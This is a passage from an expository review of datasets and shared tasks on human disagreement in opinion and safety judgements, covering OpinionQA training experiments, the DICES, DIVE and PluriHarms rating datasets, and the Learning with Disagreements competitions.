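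Training a model to predict the most common answer is a poor substitute for training it on the full distribution of answers. Suh and colleagues compared their method with Modular Pluralism, which combines several models trained on texts from different communities. Modular Pluralism got the most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, against 72.7% for a prompted model, but its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, well above that of a uniform guess.

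These results weaken the claim that models' survey answers are only an artefact of order and labels. They do not resolve the objection from Röttger and colleagues, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same kind of multiple-choice question. More data would improve the predictions, but slowly. The researchers estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would bring Mistral 7B down to 0.07, still more than twice the human floor.

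Individual answers allow a harder test, predicting one person's opinions from that person's other answers. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) did this with data on American voters, Swiss candidates and German parties rather than with OpinionQA. Training the model on known answers and rewarding it for reaching the right answer through reasoning generally worked better than the alternatives. Neutral positions remained hard to predict, and accuracy varied across the political spectrum.

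### How a small majority in the training data grows

OpinionQA has also supplied training data for controlled experiments on post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, including 200 that separate Democrats from Republicans. They used half of the questions for training and had each one reworded in 25 ways. From these they created 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using common post-training methods in various orders.

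On questions covered in training, if most of the examples favoured one group, the model gave that group's answers even more often than the examples did. This happened with all the training routes. It also happened when the researchers used the full distribution over answers, so always choosing the most probable answer does not fully explain it. On questions outside the training data, the models also favoured the larger group, though less strongly. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the training mixture much more closely.

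The result suggests how feedback training could have produced text-davinci-003's one-sided answers. If somewhat more than half of the feedback favours a view, training can make the model give that view almost every time. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiment used small models and artificial data, and OpenAI's training data are not public.

The lean was sometimes hard to remove. A second round of training on example answers split evenly between the groups brought Llama 3.1 8B back to the middle, whatever its starting point. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead left it close to where it had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to return to the middle. Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models trained on a partisan model's output picked up its lean, even when the training text contained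 no explicit opinion questions.

The experiment counts a model as balanced when it sides with each group equally often. It does not measure whether the model matches the spread of opinion within a group, because the researchers reduced every group to its majority answer. Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a way to find such imbalances, not as a target for developers to optimise.

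## DICES and PluriHarms, two sets of safety ratings from many raters

Few opinion poll questions concern what an AI system should say or do, but two datasets contain AI safety ratings from large groups of raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings of a chatbot's replies (DICES stands for "Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety"). *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides ratings of requests that a user might make to a chatbot. Both datasets include each rater's answers and details about the rater.

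Safety datasets usually have three to five raters per item, but DICES and PluriHarms have between 60 and 123. The average sampling error on an evenly divided item is 19 percentage points with five raters and 4 with 104.

### What the DICES raters judged

The items in DICES are two samples that Aroyo and colleagues drew from about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot described in 2022. The people who talked to it were told to provoke an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, with the earlier turns as context.

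| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 in India and the US | 123 in the US |
| Raters per conversation | 60–70 | all 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters flagged as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
| Safety label from an expert | no | yes |

The larger sample allows comparisons between two countries, and the smaller one between groups within one country. Most published analyses use the smaller one because every rater in it judged every conversation. Its conversations are more provocative, since the researchers chose them so that about half already had an "unsafe" label.

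For DICES-350, the researchers planned to have ten raters for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). After 19 raters were removed, 104 remained, of whom 49 belonged to Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial, a category the plan did not include. Some combinations therefore have very few raters. *GRASP*, a later paper by the same team, counts only two White millennials, although its age totals conflict with those in the original paper.

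### How sixteen answers become one label

Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered 16 questions about the reply:

- eight on harmful content, meaning content that could directly lead to serious harm to people or animals
- four on unfair bias, such as inciting hatred against a group
- one on misinformation
- one on political affiliation, which includes engaging in controversial topics
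- two on Google's policies about polarising topics and endorsements, such as promoting a brand or a celebrity.

Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A rater's overall label is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer is "no".

The overall label is therefore calculated from the rater's answers, and the rater may not agree with it. A rater who thinks a reply is harmless but notices that it recommends a brand is counted as having called it unsafe. Balagopalan and colleagues found that applying a rule to the features raters report tends to produce more violations than asking raters for the judgement itself.

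The rule also magnifies mistakes. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of the questions, and the mistakes were independent, the rater would label 28% of safe replies "unsafe" with 16 questions and 38% with 24. Real mistakes are probably not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why rates of "unsafe" in the two samples are hard to compare.

Of the 36,400 overall labels in DICES-350, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in the dataset in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 labelled the reply unsafe, 35 safe and 8 unsure. Among Black raters, 70% labelled it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, so a panel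 of only White raters would probably have reached the opposite verdict from a panel of only Black raters.

SimBench, the benchmark of human responses by Hu and colleagues, includes DICES-990, but its question can differ from those the raters answered. In its sample item, the model must say whether it considers the last reply unsafe overall for any reason, whereas the raters answered a long list of specific questions. A model could match people's overall impressions and still miss the published distribution. The sample item also shows how dated the material is. The person says little more than that they are fine, and the chatbot answers that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. People now use chatbots for much longer and more complicated work, and DICES doesn't cover replies of that kind.

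### Experts were stricter than the crowd

Each conversation in DICES-350 also has a safety label from an expert at Google, who gave a reason for it. A group of five experts checked the label. These experts write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations.

The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and most raters said "safe" on 30% (about 105 conversations), while the reverse happened on 4% (about 14). This imbalance is more striking because the one-"yes" rule should make the crowd look strict.

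Majority voting accounts for some of the gap. If 45% of raters flag a reply, the majority label is still "safe". Treating a reply as unsafe when, for example, a third of raters flag it would bring the crowd closer to the expert on many of the 105 conversations, but it would also increase the number of conversations that only the crowd rejects. Anyone with the individual labels can try different thresholds, and the right one depends on how bad it is to miss an unsafe reply compared with blocking a safe one.

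The experts may also have interpreted the questions differently, since they knew Google's policies in detail while the raters relied more on their own understanding. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, a study of the same 350 conversations, links the disagreements to the structure and content of the dialogue and to the reasons for the ratings, and argues against treating the expert label as the truth. The expert label is good evidence of whether a reply broke Google's policies at the time, but weaker evidence of whether the public would find it unsafe.

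### Which groups agree among themselves

Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within each ethnic group in several ways, and the ranking of the groups depended on the measure. White raters agreed most when agreement was measured as the share who gave the most popular answer, but Latine raters had the highest Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Members of a group that nearly always answers "safe" will often agree, but the group's alpha can still be low because most of that agreement is expected by chance.

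High agreement within a group does not show that the group has its own view, because its members may agree just as much with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore divided one by the other:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and all other raters

An index above 1 means a group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders, while an index below 1 means they agree less, which suggests the group combines people with different views. To test whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the index.

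Neither age nor gender had a significant index on its own. Among the ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a significant index, at 1.14. Grouping raters by both ethnicity and gender showed larger differences.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
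| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men were the most distinct group, largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Their index, which is based on nine people, was also the only one in the table that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The absolute levels of agreement may matter more than the ratios. Agreement within these groups never exceeded 0.24, so two White men, or two Latine women, still often disagreed, and a rater's group is little help in predicting how that person will label a particular reply. The pattern may also be specific to this task. When Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to a dataset of offensive social media comments, labelled by about 4,300 raters from eight world regions, both age and region had significant effects.

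### Separating the group from the person and the conversation

If Black raters flag more replies than White raters, the cause could be a few very strict individuals. In DICES-990, where each rater saw only some of the conversations, it could also be that one group happened to get worse conversations. Homan and colleagues dealt with both problems by fitting Bayesian multilevel models to the two samples together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 overall ratings. In simplified form, the model is

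rating = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Here αᵢ is the strictness of rater i, and γⱼ is how unsafe conversation j generally seems. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the effect of belonging to that group. ε is the remaining error. The model treats "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as three steps on one scale. A second version lets the effects of gender, age and education differ between ethnic groups.

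Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. A single "Asian" category hides this difference. If the Asian women in DICES-350 included both groups, that could explain why they agreed with each other so little.

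The severity of the harm also mattered more to some raters than to others. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. But only ten raters were Indigenous. The model also estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as White raters to flag content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71 and so includes 1, which would mean no difference.

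Homan and colleagues write in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". These claims are hard to reconcile, so the paper is not good evidence for an age effect in either direction.

Demographics added little to the model's overall fit. Differences between individual raters and between conversations alone accounted for 59% of the variation. Adding demographic variables and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%, and including combinations of demographic groups did not raise it further. These combinations may describe real patterns, but most differences between raters seem to be personal.

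### The raters who were removed

Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. The team inspected suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone, but a careful rater with unusual standards could still have looked unreliable.

Based on the published counts before and after, the team removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. It removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, the group with the highest alpha. With only 19 removals, some of the difference between groups could be chance. But if disagreement contributed to the decisions, the remaining raters agree more than the original group did, and the analyses leave out some of the disagreement that DICES was meant to preserve. The public files include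 the flagged raters, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on removing them.

### Language models as DICES raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the raters in DICES-350. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating of each conversation, higher than the median human rater's 0.51.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could replace one rater, and the result was less favourable. For each conversation, they drew three human ratings, replaced one with the model's and measured how much the panel's agreement changed. They repeated this on many random samples. A model passes if they can be confident that it increases disagreement by no more than a tenth.

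Three human raters had an alpha of 0.20, so their disagreement was 0.80 and the test allowed a model to reduce alpha by up to 0.08. Replacing one rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced alpha to 0.14, and GPT-5.6 Terra reduced it to 0.16. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, raised it, to 0.22. Gemini 3.7 Flash reduced alpha to 0.06, which is a larger loss than the test allows. A model with a smaller loss can still fail if the estimate is too uncertain. General ability does not explain the results, because Gemma did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro here but worse on Scruples, where Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45 and Gemma reduced it to 0.27.

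The two studies can both be right, because correlation measures whether a model ranks conversations in the same order as people, regardless of how many it flags. A model that ranks them well but is much stricter than the raters would have a high correlation and still lower a panel's agreement. The panel test also rewards agreement, so it cannot show whether a model reproduces the raters' disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where human alpha is at least 0.2, which DICES-350 barely reaches.

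### DIVE extends the method to images

Many of the same researchers later built DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a similar dataset for image generators, which they introduced in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,000 prompt-image pairs, with each image generated by a model from its prompt. Of these pairs, 450 concern bias, 300 sexually explicit content and 250 violence.

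The recruitment grid was finer than the one in DICES and was filled more evenly. It crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, for 30 cells with 23 to 25 recruits each. The main analysis uses 637 raters. Each rated about 50 pairs, and each pair had raters from 20 to 30 of the cells. They used five-point scales to rate how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and they could explain their answers. The paper gives both 31,980 and 35,164 as the number of ratings. The larger figure may include ratings from people who failed attention checks, which are in the dataset but not in the main results.

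The demographic differences were small but statistically clear. When raters scored how harmful an image was to themselves, a randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and only 0.503 for a member of Generation Z compared with a member of Generation X. The groups differed less when raters judged how harmful others would find the image, with all three figures closer to 0.5.

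Rastogi and colleagues also used the group association index. Black members of Generation Z had the highest value, at about 1.39, followed by Black millennials at 1.30, while Generation Z as a whole had only 1.04. White men did not stand out here, which is another reason to be cautious about the result from the nine White men in DICES-350.

To see whether these differences would change decisions, the researchers simulated panels of five raters. They counted the images that a panel from one group would usually flag but a panel of everyone else would usually pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 such images about bias, or roughly 6% of the 450. For women, there were 9 to 14 in each of the three categories. The choice of raters would therefore change decisions for a minority of images, especially those about bias.

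DIVE seems to reverse the earlier finding about experts. Five raters with training in safety policy had already judged each image, and a majority had flagged only 24% of the 1,000 images. These raters and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed many images about bias that the diverse raters considered harmful.

The selection of images explains part of this. Each image had six earlier votes, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from the policy raters. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images with three "unsafe" votes, followed by those with two. In both cases most of the policy raters had voted "safe", so the miss rate would probably be lower on an ordinary sample. Results also vary with the type of content. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found some violent images that experts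 considered unsafe and diverse raters considered safe. The DIVE researchers did not record the policy raters' demographics, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of background.

They also tried steering a small Gemma model with four billion parameters. Without demographic information, its scores barely correlated with people's (rank correlation 0.02). When the prompt named an age group, gender and ethnicity, the correlation rose to 0.23, and adding examples did not raise it more. The improvement was about the same for every group, so it may have come from asking the model to imagine a person rather than from knowledge of how the groups differ.

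### The borderline requests in PluriHarms

DICES contains many replies that are plainly harmless, because its researchers had to use whatever conversations they got. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues instead created requests to a chatbot that people were likely to disagree about. The dataset has 150 of these requests, and the same 100 people rated all of them.

To make the requests, the researchers started with 5,692 risky requests from an existing safety test and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each at 11 levels of harm, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, which produced 62,612 requests. Other models then labelled each request with the harmful actions and effects it might involve, such as criminal activity or physical harm, and the human values at stake, such as privacy. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate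 sets and keeps the best, to choose 150 requests that covered these categories evenly. They aimed to take 64% of the 150 from the three middle levels of harm and only 2% from the two extremes.

The raters, recruited in the US through the website Prolific, gave each request a score from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was asking about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was asking how to traffic children. The raters also filled in questionnaires about their values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI, information that DICES does not include.

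The intended level of harm had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, so DeepSeek's harm levels were a reasonable but far from perfect guide to those ratings. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One example asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in connection with self-harm, which could come from a researcher or someone in danger.

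Because the researchers selected for disagreement, PluriHarms cannot show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. The requests are also machine-generated. Real users often reveal more about their purpose over several messages, and these details may affect a rater's judgement. Raters judged each request without seeing a reply, so someone who rated a request as harmful might have accepted a careful answer to it.

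### How much the request and the rater explain

Li and colleagues fitted a series of regressions to the 15,000 ratings and reported how much of the variation each set of features explained.

| Features | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Of the request: harm level, actions, effects and values | 27.3% |
| Of the rater: demographics and psychology | 2.3% |
| Of the rater, including combinations of traits | 6.9% |

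Harm to children, self-harm and crime in a request were associated with the highest ratings. Psychological and social harm were associated with lower ratings, so raters seemed to care most about immediate, physical danger. On average, raters who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

The variation outside this 27.3% may not all be disagreement between people, because the features describe each request only roughly. Two requests with identical features could still differ in how harmful they seem. A regression using each request's average rating would explain at least as much of the variation, and probably more.

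The figures for raters are also limited because a person's age or empathy is the same for all 150 requests, so by itself it can only predict whether that person is generally strict or lenient. It cannot predict that someone will be strict about sexual content and lenient about crime. Li and colleagues tested for such patterns by combining raters' traits with features of the requests, and found many significant but small effects. For instance, the weight raters gave to harm to children varied with their ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics.

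The rise from 2.3% to 6.9% should also be read with caution. The second regression used 24 predictors to describe 100 people, which makes it easy to fit quirks of the sample. It gave each request, but not each rater, its own baseline. It therefore treated 150 ratings by one person much like ratings by 150 people, which makes effects look more certain than they are. Homan and colleagues' model of DICES avoided this problem by estimating each rater's strictness separately.

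### Predicting one rater's scores

Although traits explain only a small share of the variation, a model can predict an individual's ratings by learning from that person's earlier ones. Li and colleagues gave models ratings for 100 of the requests and tested them on the other 50. In the personalised condition, the models received ratings from the person whose answers they had to predict. In the aggregated condition, they received averages over all raters. The table shows the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

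| Model and method | Average ratings | The rater's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shown rated examples | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1, shown rated examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written summary of values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Random guessing had an error of 38.6 points, and GPT-4.1 without any ratings had 26.3. So learning the crowd's average barely helped GPT-4.1, while learning from the individual reduced its error by about a quarter. Personalisation improved SafetyAnalyst by 14%, but it still did worse than general-purpose models given no ratings. WildGuard, another specialised model, had an error of 40.3 points when it classified each request as simply harmful or harmless, slightly worse than guessing. Using its probabilities instead reduced the error to 36.4.

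Examples worked better than a written summary of the rater's values, which suggests that the summary left out much of what distinguished raters. Refusals and incomplete answers affect some of the other results. Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the cases, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error of 19.7 points but completed only 65.6% of them.

It is less clear how much the models learned about each person's values. A hundred ratings also show whether someone is generally strict and whether they use the whole scale or stay near the middle. Li and colleagues' main comparison includes random guessing but not the obvious baseline of predicting each rater's own average for every request, so the gain could come mostly from learning how a person uses the scale.

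## The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

In the PluriHarms experiment, a rater's earlier scores helped models predict that rater's later ones, but a single research team chose the methods and the comparisons. A shared task is a public competition in which many teams work on the same problem. The organisers release labelled data for training, and then test items without labels. Teams submit predictions for the test items, the organisers score and rank them, and the teams can then describe their systems in short papers.

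Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, is a series of shared tasks on data with disaggregated labels. The 2021 and 2023 editions were part of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions on the meaning of language, and the 2025 edition accompanied the NLPerspectives workshop. Only the 2023 edition comes close to normative judgement, with labels for hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensiveness. The other two are useful mainly as evidence about methods.

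### 2021: five datasets and one entry

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) combined five existing datasets. Raters had labelled parts of speech in tweets, said whether a phrase referred to something already mentioned, chosen the funnier of two short texts, and sorted two sets of photographs into categories. The average number of labels per item ranged from 2.5 for photographs of outdoor scenes to 51 for small pictures of animals and vehicles. Only the humour dataset lacks a right answer, and what people find funny is more a matter of taste than of norms.

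The organisers scored each system twice, using F1 against a single reference label and cross-entropy against the soft label. For some datasets they transformed the votes before scoring, so the soft label was not always the share of raters who chose each label.

More than 100 groups signed up, but only one, called UOR, submitted predictions. Two others told the organisers that they had not developed a new method. The edition's most useful evidence therefore comes from the organisers' baselines. For four of the datasets, they trained the same model once on majority labels and once on soft labels. Soft labels, which record how raters divided, gave better F1 and cross-entropy on all four, so they also helped the model find the reference answer. On the animals and vehicles, F1 rose from 0.646 to 0.698 and cross-entropy fell from 2.610 to 1.052.

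Although UOR trained on majority labels, it did better still on those pictures, with an F1 of 0.769 and a cross-entropy of 0.827. It used a stronger image model and a better training technique, which evidently mattered more on this dataset than the form of the labels. On each of the other four datasets, it did worse than the best baseline on both measures.

### 2023: hate speech, misogyny, abuse and offensiveness

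For the second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) dropped the images and chose four datasets for which they thought a single true label made little sense.

| Dataset | Items | Question | Raters | Labels per item | Items with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit | Is it hate speech? | 6 | 6 | 69% |
| ArMIS | 943 Arabic tweets | Is it misogynistic or sexist? | 3 | 3 | 65% |
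| ConvAbuse | 4,050 conversations with chatbots | Is the user abusive? | 8 | 2–8 | 86% |
| MD-Agreement | 10,753 tweets on Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19 | Is it offensive? | over 800 | 5 | 42% |

The overview's own table gives six labels per item for MD-Agreement, but its text and its sample tweets have five.

Calling a tweet hateful or sexist usually means condemning it, so these labels are much closer to moral judgements than part-of-speech labels are. But they are not quite judgements about what anyone should do, because a rater can find a tweet offensive and still think the platform should leave it up. None of the four datasets has labels for whether a tweet should stay up.

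The majority labels in HS-Brexit can hide disagreement between its two groups of raters, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people in a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group saw none. These tweets were tied 3–3, and the organisers broke ties by picking a label at random. Each group has only three people, though, so individual temperament could explain some of the pattern. This is an even bigger problem in ArMIS, whose raters were a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. If the conservative man disagrees with the other two, the data can't show whether the reason is politics, gender or something personal.

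Participation was much higher than in 2021. More than 130 groups registered and 30 submitted predictions. The winner, Duxy, had the best average rank across the four datasets, coming first on ConvAbuse and joint first on MD-Agreement. Neither Duxy nor any of the next six teams wrote a paper, so little is known about why their systems did well. Leonardelli and colleagues report, from partial descriptions, that the top two teams trained on soft labels. Some of the worst systems apparently did too.

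The organisers also measured how the 14 best systems performed at different levels of rater agreement. Where the raters were split between 40% and 60%, the systems' top answer was wrong 46% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Some of this error is unavoidable, because when six raters split 3–3, the organisers pick the majority label at random, and no system can predict that label correctly more than half the time on average.

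Early results gave some signs that information about raters helps. Two teams modelled disagreement on MD-Agreement using the raters' codes. One estimated how reliably each rater followed the majority, and the other measured how much each topic divided people. They finished sixth and joint seventh, each team's best placing on any dataset. The SafeWebUH team found that its predictions for HS-Brexit improved when it used the raters' group. But the iLab team, which trained a separate output for each rater to preserve minority views, came twentieth overall. There are no papers from the leading teams, so these results are suggestive at best.

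### Why the organisers gave up cross-entropy

The 2023 ranking used cross-entropy, which puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error, and this badly distorted the scores on ArMIS. The organisers' baseline always predicted the more common label, apparently with complete certainty, and scored 8.908. Nitrogen_pump had the same F1 as the baseline (41.7), so it probably also chose that label every time, but its cross-entropy was 0.688. A system that predicted 50/50 for every tweet would get almost the same score (0.693 in natural logarithms), so nearly all of Nitrogen_pump's advantage over the baseline seems to come from hedging rather than from any knowledge of the tweets. Another team, babysong, had a higher F1 of 59.4 but the worst cross-entropy of all, 11.595.

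For example, suppose four of six raters say a tweet is not hate speech and two say it is. One system gives "not hate speech" a probability of 99%, and another gives it 99.99%. For practical purposes they have made the same mistake, and their Manhattan distances from the raters are nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.67. But the second system's cross-entropy is about twice the first's, at 3.07 compared with 1.54.

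Cross-entropy scores also rise as votes become more divided, which makes scores hard to compare across datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues gave this as the reason most systems in 2023 had higher scores on ArMIS and MD-Agreement than on the other two datasets.

In 2025 the organisers used Manhattan distance for labels without an order and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. This removed the unlimited penalties for binary labels, but scores are still not comparable across all the datasets, because the largest possible Wasserstein distance is 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 and 10 on a scale from −5 to 5.

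### 2025: predicting the split and predicting each rater

The third edition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Possible answers | Items | Raters | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | how sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4–6 |
| MultiPICo | whether a reply on Twitter or Reddit is ironic | yes or no | 18,778, in nine languages | 506 | 2–21, on average 5 |
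| Paraphrase dataset | how closely two questions match in meaning | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither | one or more of the three | 500 | 4 | 1–6 |

None of these labels are normative. A rater who calls a reply ironic is interpreting it rather than judging whether it was acceptable. The edition is still relevant here because it asked teams to predict both the soft label and each rater's answer for the same items.

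One item in the paraphrase dataset pairs the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four raters scored the pair −1, −3, 5 and 4, so two thought the questions differed and two thought they were nearly the same. In the soft-label task, a system has to assign a quarter of the probability to each of the four scores. In the rater-level task, it has to predict each rater's score. The organisers average the errors over the raters and divide by the length of the scale, which is 10 here.

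The table scores some invented predictions for this item. The soft label for each row is what the four predictions give when pooled.

| Predicted scores for raters 1 to 4 | Wasserstein distance from the soft label | Rater-level error |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 5, 4 (the true scores) | 0 | 0 |
| −2, −2, 4, 4 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 4, 4, −2, −2 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 0.325 |

The system that predicts 4, 4, −2, −2 captures the division among raters but assigns each camp the other's ratings. It gets a good soft-label score and a very poor rater-level score. The system that predicts 1 for everyone misses the division, but its rater-level error is about half as large.

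The competition drew 53 registrations and 15 teams. The next table has the results for the three highest-ranked teams and for a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower numbers are better.

| Task and dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, sarcasm | **0.746** | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Soft label, irony | **0.422** | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
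| Soft label, paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | **0.983** | 3.231 |
| Soft label, inference | 0.449 | 0.382 | **0.233** | 0.595 |
| Rater-level, sarcasm | **0.156** | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Rater-level, irony | **0.289** | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Rater-level, paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.134 | **0.080** | 0.362 |
| Rater-level, inference | 0.270 | 0.228 | **0.124** | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks on average rank. Opt-ICL and the runner-up, DeMeVa, prompted large language models with a rater's earlier labels. The third team, twinhter, trained a much smaller model based on BERT and did best on the two small datasets. Those datasets have only 50 test items each, so even sizeable differences in score can be due to chance. Using a statistical test, the organisers ranked all three teams joint first for the paraphrase soft labels, although their scores ranged from 0.983 to 1.200.

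Irony was the hardest dataset for predicting individuals. Opt-ICL mispredicted 28.9% of the labels, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent answer, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Opt-ICL improved more on the baseline for sarcasm, where its predictions were off by about 0.8 of a step on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

The irony soft labels have a lot of sampling noise. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, the share among five raters differs from 30% by 17 percentage points on average, which is a Manhattan distance of 0.35. Some replies are less divisive, so the average distance due to sampling alone is probably lower, but part of Opt-ICL's distance of 0.422 must come from the small number of raters.

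### Whether knowing the raters helps predict the split

The three leading teams predicted each rater's answer and then pooled the predictions, instead of predicting the soft label directly. Leonardelli and colleagues took this as a sign that understanding raters' behaviour improves predictions overall, and wrote that all the best systems used some information about the raters.

PromotionGo is an exception because it used no information about raters and still tied for first place, with a score of 0.428, in the irony soft-label task, the only task it entered. (The overview's text attributes this result to the paraphrase dataset, but its tables show that PromotionGo did not enter that one.) The team trained a multilingual model to minimise the same kind of distance that the organisers used for scoring, added translated and reworded examples, and averaged several models.

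Another exception is Uncertain Mis(Takes), which tied with twinhter on the inference soft labels. It estimated disagreement from the item itself, by having a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measuring how far they fell into incompatible groups. The theory is that an ambiguous item has several explanations that don't imply one another.

The soft-label task also differs from predicting what the public would say. For each test item, Opt-ICL pooled its predictions for the particular people who had labelled it. A system that predicts those people's labels accurately can anticipate a skewed sample, so it could in principle beat the best score achievable without knowing which raters were drawn. This is a legitimate way to win the competition, but it would not help a developer who wants to know how a population of strangers would split.

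### How the winning system worked

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, started from the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. They prepared and used it as follows:

- They trained it on more than 40 datasets that involve human variation or uncertainty. Each training text contained a series of examples with answers, so the model practised inferring a pattern from the examples in its prompt.
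- They trained it again on each competition dataset, with all the labels in a given text coming from the same rater.
- To predict a new label, they gave the model the rater's demographic details and as many of that rater's earlier labels as fitted into 3,000 tokens, followed by the new item. On average this meant 16 earlier labels for irony and about 30 for the other datasets.
- They read off the probability of each possible answer. For the rater-level task they submitted the most probable answer to a yes-or-no question and the median on a scale, because the median minimises the expected absolute error.

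They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the rater-level errors.

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One earlier label instead of many | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the competition dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
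| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
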